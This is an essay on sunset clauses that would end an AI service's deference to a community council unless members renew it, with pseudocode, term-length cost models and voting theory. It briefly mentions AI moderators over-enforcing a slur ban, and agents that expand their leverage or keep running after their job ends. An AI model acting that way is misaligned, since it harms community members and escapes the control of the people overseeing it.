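# Sunset clauses for AI deference to community authorities

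## Why an AI's deference to a community authority might need an end date

A sunset clause is a rule that ends a power on a set date unless someone acts to continue it. Legislatures have attached such clauses to laws and public agencies for decades. The same rule could apply to an AI system that serves a particular community and follows its council, clergy or elders on questions of the community's values. The system would follow them for a fixed term, then stop unless the community had renewed the arrangement.

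Here, a community authority is a person or body that a community, or an outsider, treats as entitled to speak for the community's values. The definition includes outsiders because a software company or a ministry may pick a spokesman whom many members would not have picked. Deference means that the AI follows the authority's ruling even when its own reading of the community's values differs. When the two agree, an observer cannot tell whether the AI is deferring or has simply read the community's values accurately.

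No deployed AI system appears to have deference that expires. Audrey Tang and Caroline Green's Civic AI project does propose a bounded local AI steward, the Kami, that would stay "sunset-ready". Most of the evidence therefore comes from other things that expire, mainly laws, agencies and official recognition, and not all of it applies equally well to software.

A hypothetical community of 1,000 adults uses a single AI service for questions of custom: how long a household stays in mourning, who may have a plot in the burial ground, what the communal kitchen can serve on a fast day. The service follows a nine-member council on all of these questions. It also runs the bookings and work rotas that depend on the answers.

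### Reasons to defer

An AI that did not defer to the council would have to work out the community's customs for itself, and recent models are not good at this. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed language models as newcomers in small simulated communities, set in places such as a café or a post office. Each community enforced one hidden rule, for example about which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. A newcomer that broke the rule could still finish its errand, but a red cross publicly marked the offence. After 200 steps of acting and watching, the model had to run new errands using whatever rule it had inferred. The strongest model completed 55.3% of the test episodes without a violation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0%, and 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. Most of that model's difficulty was therefore in inferring the rule, which it would not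 have to do if an authority told it what the rule was.

In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer agent had to learn an arbitrary convention, such as writing "brimble" for "because", before the other agents would share their reasoning with it. When those agents also had quirks that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied those too, and kept copying them after the researchers added a penalty for doing so.

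Both teams used rules without any moral content, so that no model could have seen them in training, and both experiments had a correct answer that the researchers had written themselves. Members of a real community disagree about what its values are, which makes the task harder, but many of those values are written down, which makes it easier. The fairly narrow finding that carries over is that models are much better at following a stated rule than at discovering an unstated one. The experiments don't show whether a council would state the right rule.

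Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics who worked on both papers, has a broader argument for looking to authorities. In the account she developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast, a group's norms hold because ordinary members penalise the same conduct, by criticism or exclusion as much as by force. To do that, they need a common source for what counts as wrong. The source can stay unspoken in a small band, but gaps and disputes multiply as groups become larger and more varied, so people come to rely on an identifiable body, such as a court or a council, to settle them. On this basis, Hadfield advises that an AI agent should consult the society's normative institutions when it acts, because a list of values fixed in training will always leave cases out. The agent should also watch whether people still heed those institutions.

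That last condition matters a great deal here. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes simulated agents that learned which institution had authority from the sanctions they met when they followed or ignored it. When the community was just the learner and one other member, it was reasonable enough for the learner to follow an institution that the other member ignored. As more members ignored the institution, the learner came to disobey it too. On this view, the council's authority depends on how the 1,000 adults treat it, so it can change even if the council's membership and name stay the same.

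In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) argues that a developer lacks the standing to settle a community's disputes by itself. He describes a "political community deficit" in which AI systems are not grounded in the shared life of any particular people, and a company that drafts its model's principles alone is asking the public to trust it with political choices. He proposes that the public of each jurisdiction write the principles, which is quite different from having an AI follow nine councillors. If Abiri is right, his objection also applies to a council that the developer chose without asking the community.

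Another, older argument does not depend on the authority being right. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, defined deference as an AI system leaving certain decisions to humans, possibly even when it better understands what is right or what they will later prefer. In its example, a doctor is confident that a bedridden patient should have an anaesthetic and expects the patient to refuse. The law requires her to ask, and she does not slip the drug in with the other medicines. The agenda also distinguishes deferring when the human is more likely to be correct from deferring when the human will think the AI should have deferred. These policies lead to different decisions when the human is mistaken but still wants deference, for example to keep humans in control.

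The analogy supports deferring to the community more than it supports deferring to the council, because a patient decides about his own body, while nine councillors decide for 991 other adults, some of whom never agreed to this. *ARCHES* also warns against too much deference, noting that an AI that runs a city's electrical grid could cause many deaths if it lets one person decide to shut it down. Mourning rotas are very different from a power grid, but deference needs limits in both cases.

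At least one released model already has a general instruction to defer. Apertus is an open language model from the Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration of Swiss universities. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) includes the model's charter. Under Article 7.5, the model should prefer local and decentralised solutions, "deferring to the most appropriate level of expertise or authority when necessary". The shorter version in the recommended system prompt, the standing instructions for a chatbot, mentions expertise but not authority. Neither version names the appropriate level, gives a way to find it, or sets a time limit on the deference. The preamble promises that the charter itself will adapt "through participatory refinement", but gives no dates.

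### How deference entrenches

Entrenchment happens when a position becomes harder to challenge because somebody already holds it. Human authorities often entrench themselves. An AI that carries out their rulings could speed this up, even if the authorities act in good faith and the AI isn't trying to entrench them.

Suppose the council rules that a bereaved household stays off the work rota for forty days. Before the service existed, people passed on such rulings themselves. The kitchen manager and the burial-ground keeper would apply this one slightly differently, and a few families might not hear of it. Now the service receives the ruling the day the council makes it and applies it to every rota and question from then on. This is an improvement for most households, since they get the same answer from everyone they ask and can plan around it.

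Suppose also that 120 of the 1,000 adults come from families that mourn for seven days. For years the kitchen manager let them back on the rota after a week. The council had never approved this and may not have known about it. When the service takes over the rota, the exception disappears without anyone deciding to abolish it, because it was only the manager's habit. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives a similar online example, in which AI moderators rigidly enforce a rule against slurs and ban members of minorities who have reclaimed the words. A human moderator from the group would probably have allowed them to use the words. The 120 can ask the council for a formal exemption, but they have to ask in public and win a majority of its nine members, when before they needed only one sympathetic manager.

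A few years later, somebody wants to know what the community values. The rotas list forty days for everybody. Younger members of the 120 have never seen the seven-day practice, and few people ask the service about a custom it does not offer. An AI that estimated the community's values from these records would find near unanimity, and the council would appear to have reported those values accurately. The AI's own reading of the community's values was the only part of the arrangement that could have differed from the council's ruling, but by now the ruling has shaped that reading.

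Research on norm learning gives some reason to expect this last step. The models that Wynn and colleagues tested did not distinguish what a group enforces from what its members merely happen to do, so an AI could easily mistake a pattern created by the rota software for a custom. Hadfield's condition, that an AI check whether people still heed the institution, is also hard to apply here, since members heed the council on mourning partly because the service draws up the rota.

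This argument is based on how such a system would work, and nobody has tested it in a real community. Its early steps seem fairly sound where the service controls the bookings, but much weaker where it only gives advice that people can ignore. How much the service corrupts the evidence depends on its design. Developers could keep records from before the service began, log the requests it turned down, or survey members privately about what they would do if the rota allowed it. Each of these would slow the loop, but none would create an occasion when the 120 have to look at the evidence and decide something.

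### Removal and expiry

An end date creates that occasion. The idea is old. Thomas Jefferson held in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)* that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, when, by the mortality tables he used, half of the adults alive at its making would be dead. Colorado passed the first US state sunset law in 1976. Under that law, a regulatory agency ceases to exist unless new legislation renews it (Woodard and Howe, *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, 1989). Colorado still uses this system, and an agency whose renewal bill does not pass gets one year to wind up its affairs (Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services, *The Sunset Process*, 2026).

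In the invented community, a sunset clause would have the service follow the council for a fixed term. Renewal continues the deference for another term. If a term ends without a valid renewal, the deference lapses, and whatever the service follows after that is the fallback. The incumbent is the council the service is following when renewal is due.

The obvious alternative to an end date is removal on petition, where the service follows the council indefinitely unless enough adults sign a petition and the community then votes to end the arrangement. If everyone voted, and on the same day under either rule, the two rules would give the same result except in a tie. But if nobody acts, the likely error under removal is that the service keeps following a council that has lost its support, while the likely error under an end date is that it stops following a council most people still want.

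Jefferson argued that laws should expire even if the majority has the right to repeal them. The power of repeal "is not an equivalent", he wrote, because the majority cannot always get its way fairly and without impediment. In practice, the people cannot assemble themselves, factions take control of the public councils, and private interests pull representatives away from their constituents. He applied the same principle to hereditary offices and authorities, a case close to that of a council of elders.

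Madison's February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, makes what is still the best objection. The obstacles that make a bad law hard to repeal would also make a good law hard to renew. A government that had to be actively renewed by a fixed date might fall into an interregnum by accident, and periodic revision could create factions that would not otherwise exist and erode the respect that comes with age. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them, and those rights would lose value as the date approached. Madison preferred to treat silence as tacit assent.

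The two men agree that collective action is difficult. They differ on what silence means and which mistake is worse, and a community could reasonably agree with either. If the 1,000 adults are mostly content and find it easy to complain, silence is decent evidence of assent and removal on petition is enough. The case for expiry gets stronger as complaining gets harder. The AI service makes it harder because the 120 no longer have a working example of their custom to point to, and the records make it look as if hardly anyone shares their view.

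A mistaken lapse is also likely to be corrected sooner than a mistaken extension of the council's authority. People notice the lapse as soon as a family asks about mourning and the service no longer gives the council's answer, and those who want the council back include nine councillors with every reason to call a vote. If the council wrongly keeps its position, no similar change alerts people to the mistake, and the council's opponents are scattered and may not know of one another. This favours expiry, provided that the community can hold a vote quickly and the gap does little damage in the meantime.

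Some gaps in the council's authority would do damage. A family with a burial next week cannot wait for a vote, and a marriage that the council recognised last year should not come into doubt because a term ran out. These cases are the closest in the example to Madison's property rights. Madison sorted public acts into classes, raised different objections to expiry for each, and allowed that the principle could be useful in particular cases. The community could make a similar distinction by leaving past decisions about marriages and burial plots in force until someone challenges them, and putting the end date on the council's power to make the service follow new rulings.

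## How the rule would work: the record, the clock and proof of renewal

An end date on the council's power works only if someone records it and the service checks it before each action. Most of the procedure is ordinary record-keeping, but it is harder to prove to the service that a renewal took place and to keep unauthorized people from editing the record.

### The record and the check

The record needs at least six entries: the authority, the subjects on which the service follows it, the start of the term, the end, who may renew, and the fallback. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends a similar list for AI agents (models that act through other software as well as answer questions). Every permission should specify the resource, the allowed operation, its limits, its expiry, whether the holder may pass it on, and what approval it needs. People will still give instructions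 in ordinary language, but the software should turn them into something a person can review. By this standard, "follow the council on matters of custom" would be a poor entry, because nobody could tell whether it covers a shift swap on a fast day.

The seventh entry, which is easy to forget, records who has to start the renewal process. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, compares the documents that govern AI systems with the certification of aviation software, and proposes that each document state when it expires and who has to start revalidating it. If the record names nobody, the council's term could end because everyone thought someone else was organising the vote.

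In the invented community, the record and the procedure might look like this:

```
RECORD
  authority   nine-member council
  subjects    mourning, burial plots, communal kitchen
  start       1 March 2027
  end         1 March 2029
  may renew   the adult members, by majority vote
  organisers  three tellers, none of them on the council
  fallback    chosen in advance by the members

BEFORE EACH ANSWER OR BOOKING
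  if the subject is not on the list:   do not defer
  else if today is before the end:     follow the council's ruling
  else:                                follow the fallback

180 DAYS BEFORE THE END
  send every member the date, the subjects and the way to vote

WHEN AN ATTESTATION ARRIVES
  if the tellers signed it, it names this record and this term,
  it reports a majority for renewal, and the end has not passed:
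      write a new record with a new start and end
  else:
      change nothing, and publish the reason
```

The check comes before each act because a permission does not expire automatically when the reason for it ends. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that permissions given to long-lived AI agents can outlast the situation that justified them.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes an expiry time part of each permission. When a permission expires, the system deletes it from the set it consults, so it can no longer satisfy a rule. The design forbids open-ended grants. An authority meant to last for years must be renewed repeatedly, and the system logs each renewal.

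Under the same design, a delegated permission must expire no later than the permission it came from. If the council handed all food questions to a kitchen committee, the committee's authority would end on 1 March 2029 at the latest. Without that limit, a council that expected to lose the vote could appoint a friendly committee in February and give it authority for ten years.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, already contains a similar rule. It requires an agreed scope for tasks in which an assistant acts by itself, such as booking a trip. In the October 2025 version, the scope should be a record with fields for the tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Under both this rule and the one for the council, authority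 ends unless someone renews it. But the timer limits the assistant's own freedom to act, and most such tasks last hours or days, while the rule for the council would limit someone else's authority over the assistant and would run for years.

### One term in the invented community

In April 2027, a widow asks how long her household stays off the work rota. The term has not expired and mourning is on the list, so the service tells her forty days and removes her household's shifts for that period. Another member asks whether the council can make him repaint his fence. Fences are not on the list, so the service answers as it would if there were no council.

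On 2 September 2028, 180 days before the deference ends, all 1,000 adults receive the notice. It could include a count of the requests the service turned down because of a council ruling. If forty households had asked to return to the rota after seven days, many members would first learn of it from the notice. Six months is long enough for those households to find one another and for the council to answer them.

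In January 2029, 640 members vote, and 410 of them choose to renew. The tellers sign a statement, called the attestation, that gives the count, the number of the record and the new dates, and they send it to the service. The service confirms that the signatures belong to the tellers, that the attestation refers to the current term, and that it arrived in time. It then writes a new record that ends on 1 March 2031.

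None of those checks establishes that the vote was fair. Zietsman explains that aviation regulators distinguish between evidence that is present and evidence that is adequate. Adequate evidence has to demonstrate the thing in question and survive review by someone other than the person who produced it. A letter from the council's secretary reporting that the members are satisfied would be present but not adequate. The tellers' count is better, if other members can recount the ballots. If two rival sets of tellers each send a signed count, the signatures cannot show which one the service should accept.

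If the members had voted against renewal, there would be no valid attestation, and the service would move to the fallback on 1 March. The same would happen if they had voted to renew but the tellers had forgotten to send the statement. This is the accidental interregnum that Madison warned about. A reminder thirty days before the deference expires would prevent most such accidents, and the community could let a late attestation restore the deference from the day it arrives. It should not let the deference continue while it waits for the attestation, because a council that had lost the vote would then benefit from delay.

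A household whose forty days of mourning began on 20 February would still be in them when the ruling expired. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) discusses the equivalent problem in software, where an agent starts an action with permission that ends before the action takes effect. Unless the system has sequenced the action before the cut-off, it has to check the permission again just before the action takes effect. If the service applied this strictly, it might put a grieving family back on the rota after nine days. The exception for past marriages and burial plots should cover this family too, so that a ruling already applied to a named household stands for its full period. The strict rule suits actions that nobody relies on yet, such as a menu queued for a fast day on 10 March.

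### Who can change the record

The developer trained the model and can change how it treats any instruction. The operator runs the service and has the passwords to the machine that holds the record. The council may well have hired the operator. The end date exists for the benefit of the members, who probably have the least access.

A sensible division would let the council add and amend rulings but not change the end date, the list of subjects or the entry on who may renew. The operator could write a new end date only after receiving a valid attestation. Members would have to vote to change the other two. The developer would have no access to the record.

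Software permissions can enforce this division against the council, but not really against the operator, who controls the machine, or the developer, who can replace the model. Moving the service to a computer in the village hall would not solve the problem. The political scientist Allison Stanger points out in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) that an agent can run on its owner's machine and still be bound by permissions that the vendor wrote and can revise.

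The remaining protection is publicity. Civic AI proposes an Engagement Contract, a public document of about one page that sets out a system's purpose, its limits and who can pause it. The contract includes a log of every change and the reason for it. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint that depends on the previous entry, so if anyone alters an old entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. Each week the people responsible sign the current version of the contract and copy it to a public registry. Changes that do not appear in the log are invalid.

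An operator could still change the end date, but it would be hard to do secretly. A community of 1,000 could get much of the same benefit by printing the record on the notice board. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for licensing high-risk AI systems, adds a practical reason for a public log: everyone who relies on the authorisation sees the same status at the same time. This matters for the burial-ground keeper, who needs to know about a lapse as much as the service does.

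All of this assumes that the end date sits outside the model, in a file that ordinary software reads. A developer could instead train the model to stop following the council after a certain date, but that would be much harder to check. With an outside record, a tester can copy the service, set its clock to 2 March 2029, ask about mourning, and see whether the software still passes the council's ruling to the model. The software is comparing two dates, so the result is the same every time. If the rule were trained into the model, the tester would have to ask the question in hundreds of different ways, and would learn only how often the model had complied in the test.

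Zietsman argues that machine learning cannot be certified the way aviation software is, by tracing each line of code to a requirement, because the link between requirements and behaviour is statistical. But the document that governs the AI is a fixed text, so an inspector can check it even when the model's behaviour is unpredictable.

If the council's end date were set in training, it would also be awkward to renew. Under the October 2025 *Model Spec*, a model should follow the version OpenAI trained it on and ignore any later one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision in August 2026, which models trained on the older text should therefore disregard. Each time the community decided to renew, the developer would have to carry out that decision by training the model again.

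The outside record has limits. Software can compare dates, but a language model will probably have to decide whether a question is about mourning, and it can get this wrong. The model might also keep answering "forty days" after a lapse because the ruling remains in saved conversations or the operator used old answers as training data. A tester therefore has to check the model's answers as well as the record.

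### Proposals that end the whole service

Tang and Green's Kami is the most developed proposal for AI that expires unless people renew it. Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister, and Green works at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Kami stands for Knowledge Artefact Management Intelligence and borrows the Japanese word for a spirit that belongs to one place. In *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025), a podcast about the project, Tang describes an AI that serves a single community. Once the community has moved on, it can switch the AI off "with no regret".

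Civic AI acknowledges that software does not withdraw gracefully on its own, so engineers have to build in the limits. Each Kami has a defined purpose, a sunset, and caps on its computing power, its reach and the data it keeps. Going over a cap triggers a pause and a review. A Kami may not take on new work without fresh authority and local consent. Twice a year, its operators practise handing its work over to a successor.

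The project illustrates this with a story about a city that uses a bot to distribute aid after a flood. The bot is licensed to do relief work for six weeks, and deletes personal data after 90 days unless people opt in to a transfer. In the sixth week it hands its maps, tests and institutional records to the housing office. The staff check that the service will continue, then switch the bot off and log the shutdown. The public duty to house people continues, and the office takes it over.

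Civic AI also lists ways in which the scheme could fail:

- An agent may expand into new areas, or gain too much leverage within the area it already has.
- Local groups may adopt so many different standards that their systems cannot work together.
- Nobody may turn off an agent whose job is over. The project calls this a zombie agent, and its remedy is an automatic end date, alarms, and the rule "no attestation, no runtime".
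- The people who built an agent may become attached to it and resist its retirement. The remedy is term limits for the named stewards.

The zombie agent is the failure most similar to the council's case. The remedy requires action from whoever wants the system to keep running. The pseudocode above applies the same principle by allowing deference only when there is an attestation.

Stanger borrows the Kami for a smaller, more concrete example, which is imagined, like the flood bot. A county historical society keeps an AI that draws on a century of deeds, land surveys and local newspapers. A resident tracing her grandmother's farm asks it questions, and each answer cites the box and folder of its source. The AI's charter lasts three years. Unless the society's board votes to renew it, the AI retires on schedule, while the archive stays where it is.

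Both proposals end the AI service, while the rule for the council ends only the service's deference and leaves the bookings, the rotas and everything else running. The council's rule also guards against a different danger from a Kami's sunset, which protects a community from software, or a vendor, that it can no longer get rid of. Civic AI treats churches, unions, neighbourhood associations and local governments as lasting institutions, and the AI as temporary scaffolding that helps them take part. The rule for the council instead makes the institution's hold over the AI temporary.

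A Kami's sunset would do little to help the 120 adults whose families mourn for seven days. The old service could shut down on time and hand its records to a new one that follows the same council and its forty-day rule. The handover might even make matters worse, because the records would be full of forty-day absences.

Ending the whole service also makes it harder to vote no. Members who were tired of the council but liked the booking system would have to give up both or keep both. Most would presumably keep both, and the council could then claim their support. If only the AI's deference to the council is up for renewal, members can vote on the council alone, and they lose less if renewal fails.

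Stanger writes that a community must actively renew the decision to continue its Kami, but in the example the board makes that decision. This may not matter much for a historical archive, where the worst likely error is a misdated photograph that residents can correct. But if the nine councillors were the board, they would be renewing their own authority, so the record above gives the vote to the members.

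### How long a term should last

Neither Stanger's three years nor the flood bot's six weeks comes with a calculation. A simple model can show what the choice of period depends on. The model is only an illustration for the invented community, and all its numbers are invented.

Let c be the burden of holding one review, including the members' time. Let λ be the chance in any year that the council loses the community's backing. Let h be the harm done by one year of deference to a council that has already lost that backing. The term lasts T years.

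One review every T years costs c/T per year. The council loses its backing during a given term with a probability of about λT. On average this happens halfway through, so the stale deference lasts T/2 years before the next review ends it. The expected harm is λT × h × T/2 per term, or λhT/2 per year. Together:

yearly cost ≈ c/T + λhT/2

A longer term makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at T = √(2c/λh).

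Suppose a review imposes a burden of 10 units, the council has a 5% chance each year of losing its backing, and a year of stale deference does 100 units of harm. The best term is √(20/5), or two years. Reviews then account for 5 units a year and stale deference for another 5.

Nobody would know λ or h precisely, but because of the square root, errors in estimating them add fairly little to the yearly cost. If λ were really 20%, the best term would be one year, with a yearly cost of 20. Keeping the two-year term would raise that to 25. The community can also add the expected damage from accidental lapses to c. If each review carries a 5% chance of a mistaken lapse that does 40 units of damage, c rises from 10 to 12 and the best term grows to about two years and two months.

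The model's least realistic assumption so far is that a review always detects when the council has lost its backing. Members may not turn out, may not know that others share their doubts, or may renew out of habit. If each review detects the loss with probability p, detection takes 1/p reviews on average. The first review after the loss still comes T/2 years later on average, so the stale deference lasts an average of T/2 + (1/p − 1)T years, which simplifies to T(1/p − 1/2). This replaces T/2 in the formula.

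If p is only 0.1, a council without backing lasts 9.5 terms on average. With two-year terms that is 19 years. Shorter terms help, and the best is now about five and a half months, but the lowest possible yearly cost rises from 10 to about 44. (The formula overstates this a little, because it lets the council lose its backing again when it has already lost it. A corrected version gives about 39.)

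Weak reviews therefore seem to call for more frequent ones, but holding reviews more often may make each one weaker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people tire of too many reauthorisation requests and respond by telling the software to remember their approval. OpenAI similarly worries that users asked to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. Both concern one person clicking through prompts, and a community vote is a much bigger occasion. But a vote every five and a half months would soon feel routine, and each would have less new evidence to consider than a vote every two years.

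Suppose that halving the term also halves the chance of detection. The same values of c, λ and h then give:

| Term | Chance that a review detects the loss | Average length of stale deference | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | 3 years | 20 |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 3.5 years | 27.5 |
| 6 months | 0.125 | 3.75 years | 38.75 |

Under this assumption, the community holds four times as many reviews and has slightly longer periods of stale deference. Nobody has measured how p changes with the term for a community and its AI, so the true relation could be weaker. If p hardly changed, shorter terms would still be worth having.

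Spending more on each review may be the better option. Doubling c from 10 to 20 pays for itself if it raises p from 0.1 to more than about 0.19. If the extra money raised p to 0.5, the lowest yearly cost would fall from 44 to about 24, with a term of just over a year and a half. The money could fund a private survey of members, for example, or an outside group to collect objections before the vote.

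### Reviews triggered by events

The weakness of a fixed date is that if the council splits into two factions three months into the term, the service goes on following it for another 21 months. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the equivalent problem with digital passes, which can remain valid after the task they were issued for has ended. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes that a coding agent's temporary permissions expire as soon as the subtask that justified them ends. Tang describes the Kami in similar terms, as something that goes away when the need for it does.

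*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes further and has the system reassess an agent's authority whenever the relevant evidence or conditions change. That authority can never exceed a ceiling the person in charge has declared. *AI Deployment Authorisation* would suspend or revoke a licence after a serious incident, the discovery that evidence was wrong, or a change to the system beyond its approved scope.

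Some triggers can be precise numbers. In Civic AI's flood story, the contract requires a pause if refusals of aid rise by more than 25% in any district. When one district refuses 31% of claims in a day, the oversight board pauses the new rule and goes back to an older one. A community could call an early review if 100 adults sign a petition, if a third of the council resigns, or if the service turns down more than a set number of requests on one subject.

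Civic AI argues that governance should feel like a daily capability and not only a periodic vote. Event triggers come closer to this than an end date does, and they add no work in years when nothing sets them off.

The US government has moved some way in this direction for its computer systems. A rule from around 2000 required agencies to reauthorise each system every three years. In 2014, *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization*, from the government's standards institute, NIST, set out how agencies could assess their systems continuously instead. GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule* reported that some officials had been slow to give up the old practice. Under the newer rules, the responsible official sets a review frequency instead of a termination date, according to Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, a guide for software teams.

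That substitution suits computer security better than it would suit the council. Monitoring software can continuously check a system for known flaws, but no instrument can measure whether 1,000 adults still back their councillors. A review date is also weaker than an end date, because the authorisation may continue if the official misses a review.

Another problem with event triggers is that someone has to decide whether the event has happened. In 2009 NIST was considering whether to define the "significant change" that would force an agency to reauthorise a system. Walter Houser, commenting on the draft in OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), wrote that agencies had until then decided this for themselves, and that many had concluded no change needed to count as significant, largely to avoid reauthorisation. Houser also feared that if NIST did define the term, agencies might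 put off useful upgrades to avoid a review. This is one practitioner's comment, but a council deciding whether its own troubles were significant would face the same temptation to say no.

Aviation's rules for software tools deal with this by putting the burden of proof on the user. Zietsman explains that if a tool's operating environment changes, the tool loses its approval unless the applicant shows that the change makes no difference to what the tool was approved for. For the council, replacing one councillor who has died would probably make no difference, but a new rule letting councillors choose their own successors clearly would. The council would have to persuade the tellers otherwise to avoid an early vote.

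Even good triggers would miss gradual loss, which is what makes an end date attractive. The seven-day mourning custom, for example, disappeared without any event that could have set off a trigger. Zietsman therefore proposes both a list of events that end a document's validity and a date on which it expires even if none of them has occurred.

The model gives a rough idea of how triggers would affect the best term. If they immediately caught three-quarters of all losses of backing, λ would fall from 5% to 1.25% for the remaining losses, and the best term would double from two years to four. The community should be cautious about adopting the longer term, since it will not know how many losses its triggers miss. It should also let events bring the vote forward but never push the end date back, or the council could use a crisis to stay on.

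## What the AI follows after a lapse

If the members vote against renewal, the fallback entry in the record determines how the service answers a question about mourning on 1 March 2029. The entry also affects the renewal vote, because members deciding whether to keep the council have to compare it with whatever would replace it.

### Six possible fallbacks

- The service could go by its own reading of the community's values. The council's rulings will have shaped that reading, so it may well go on answering "forty days", which suits the council. On customs that nobody wrote down it would often be wrong, as the models in *NormGym* were.
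- It could apply general law, meaning the law of the country. This suits the state and members whose habits are close to the majority's. The law probably covers burials and kitchen hygiene, but is unlikely to cover how long a widow stays off a work rota.
- It could present the council's view as one among several. For mourning, it would describe both the seven-day and the forty-day custom and let the household choose, which would suit the 120 adults from seven-day families. This breaks down where one decision binds everybody, since two families cannot use the same burial plot.
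- It could freeze the last rulings, applying everything the council decided before 1 March and ignoring anything later. The council would lose only its power to change things, and the 120 would gain nothing. New questions would have no answer, and nobody could correct an old mistake.
- It could follow a caretaker for a limited period, such as the three tellers, an outsider, or the last leadership that nobody disputed. Whoever picks the caretaker gains, and a caretaker without an end date can become the next incumbent.
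- It could stop dealing with the subject. Members who know the burial-ground keeper would manage, and the rest would have to ask around. A council might seem to have most to fear from this option, but it can make the council's position in the vote stronger.

A community can choose a different fallback for each subject. Freezing the last rulings creates a problem even before any lapse, though it is probably the most tempting choice because it disrupts nothing on the first day. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, studied what happens when the last agreement automatically becomes the next fallback. In their basic model, two players repeatedly choose between two policies as circumstances change, and a policy stays in force until both agree to replace it. A player may then reject a change that would suit her this year because it would be hard to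 undo next year. Players who want nearly the same things can behave like opponents, and if they are patient enough, policy may stop changing.

Suppose illness leaves the communal kitchen short of workers for a season, and both the council and most members would accept a shorter absence for mourning. If the council's last rulings would stay in force unchanged after a lapse, the council might refuse to shorten the absence, for fear of being unable to restore the longer period.

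Dziuda and Loeper's remedy is a fallback that stays the same whatever the players last agreed, which is how they interpret an automatic sunset clause. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some fixed fallback gives higher total welfare in the long run, but not that every fixed fallback does, so the community still has to pick a good one. The problem disappears if a simple majority can change the policy by itself, so it applies here mainly if the council has something like a veto, for example because it alone writes the proposals that members vote on.

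### How a harsh fallback helps the council

The standard model of that situation comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). The model covers votes on public spending in which one body, the agenda setter, makes the only proposal. A typical setter is a school superintendent who puts next year's budget to a local referendum. If voters reject the budget, spending goes to a fallback already set by law.

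Each voter in the model has a favourite level of spending, and likes a level less the further it moves from that favourite in either direction. She votes yes if she likes the proposal at least as much as the fallback. The setter wants as much spending as possible and knows what the voters want. Everybody votes, and there is only one vote. The setter therefore has a simple problem to solve:

maximise x, provided that at least half of the voters like x at least as much as the fallback

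In the invented community, let deference run from 0, where the service never follows the council, to 100, where it always does. The median member wants 50, so at least half of the members want that much or more, and at least half want that much or less. The council wants 100 and alone words the proposal. The median member accepts a proposal x if it is no further from 50 than the fallback q:

|x − 50| ≤ |q − 50|

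If she accepts a proposal that is higher than the fallback, so does everyone who wants more deference than she does. Together they make up at least half of the members, so the council only needs to satisfy her. When the fallback, q, is below 50, the highest proposal she will accept is 100 − q, which is as far above 50 as the fallback is below it.

| Rule | What happens without agreement | Result | Distance from what the median member wants |
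|---|---|---|---|
| No sunset clause, deference now at 60 | stays at 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Sunset clause | falls to 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Sunset clause | falls to 10 | 90 | 40 |
| Sunset clause | falls to 0 | 100 | 50 |

Without a sunset clause, deference stays at 60 because most members would reject anything higher and the council would never propose anything lower. With one, the median member always ends up exactly as far from 50 as the fallback would have left her, so the council takes the whole benefit of reaching an agreement. The clause helps her only if its fallback is closer to 50 than the present level of 60, and a fallback of 10 or 0 leaves her worse off than having no clause.

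This can happen even if the council isn't greedy. Romer and Rosenthal note that a superintendent may sincerely believe the schools need the money. They also show that their result changes little if the setter has a preferred level and would not go beyond it. With a fallback of 0, a council that wanted 70 would get 70, which is still further from 50 than the original 60.

Romer and Rosenthal applied the argument to sunset laws. In the 1970s Congress considered a bill that would have required it to reauthorise government programmes at least every five years, with a review that started from zero. Going beyond their formal model, they suggested that the bill could make agencies more powerful where most legislators wanted the programme to continue, especially if overworked committees reviewed the proposals carelessly. As long as the agencies controlled the proposals, a fallback above zero would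 restrain important spending better. The equivalent for the council is a fallback that leaves it some deference even after it has lost.

### If members can amend the proposal

Suppose instead that any member may move an amendment, and that the members choose between the two versions before the final vote. The fallback is 0 and the council proposes 100. A member moves to amend the proposal to 50, and a majority chooses 50 over 100 and then over 0. The same would happen with any other fallback, because 50 beats every other level in a head-to-head vote. The council can no longer use the fallback as a threat, and the sunset clause lowers deference from 60 to 50.

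An amendment helps much less if the council's chair decides which proposals reach a vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, analysed an agenda setter who can make one proposal after another until a deadline, choosing each after seeing the last result. In a version of their example with three voters, the group starts with option A and the setter wants option D. Two of the three voters prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer D to C. In three rounds the setter can move the group from A to D, although all three voters prefer A to D. This works even if the voters foresee it. If they reject B in the first round, the remaining two rounds will end at C, and two of them prefer D to C, so those two vote for B.

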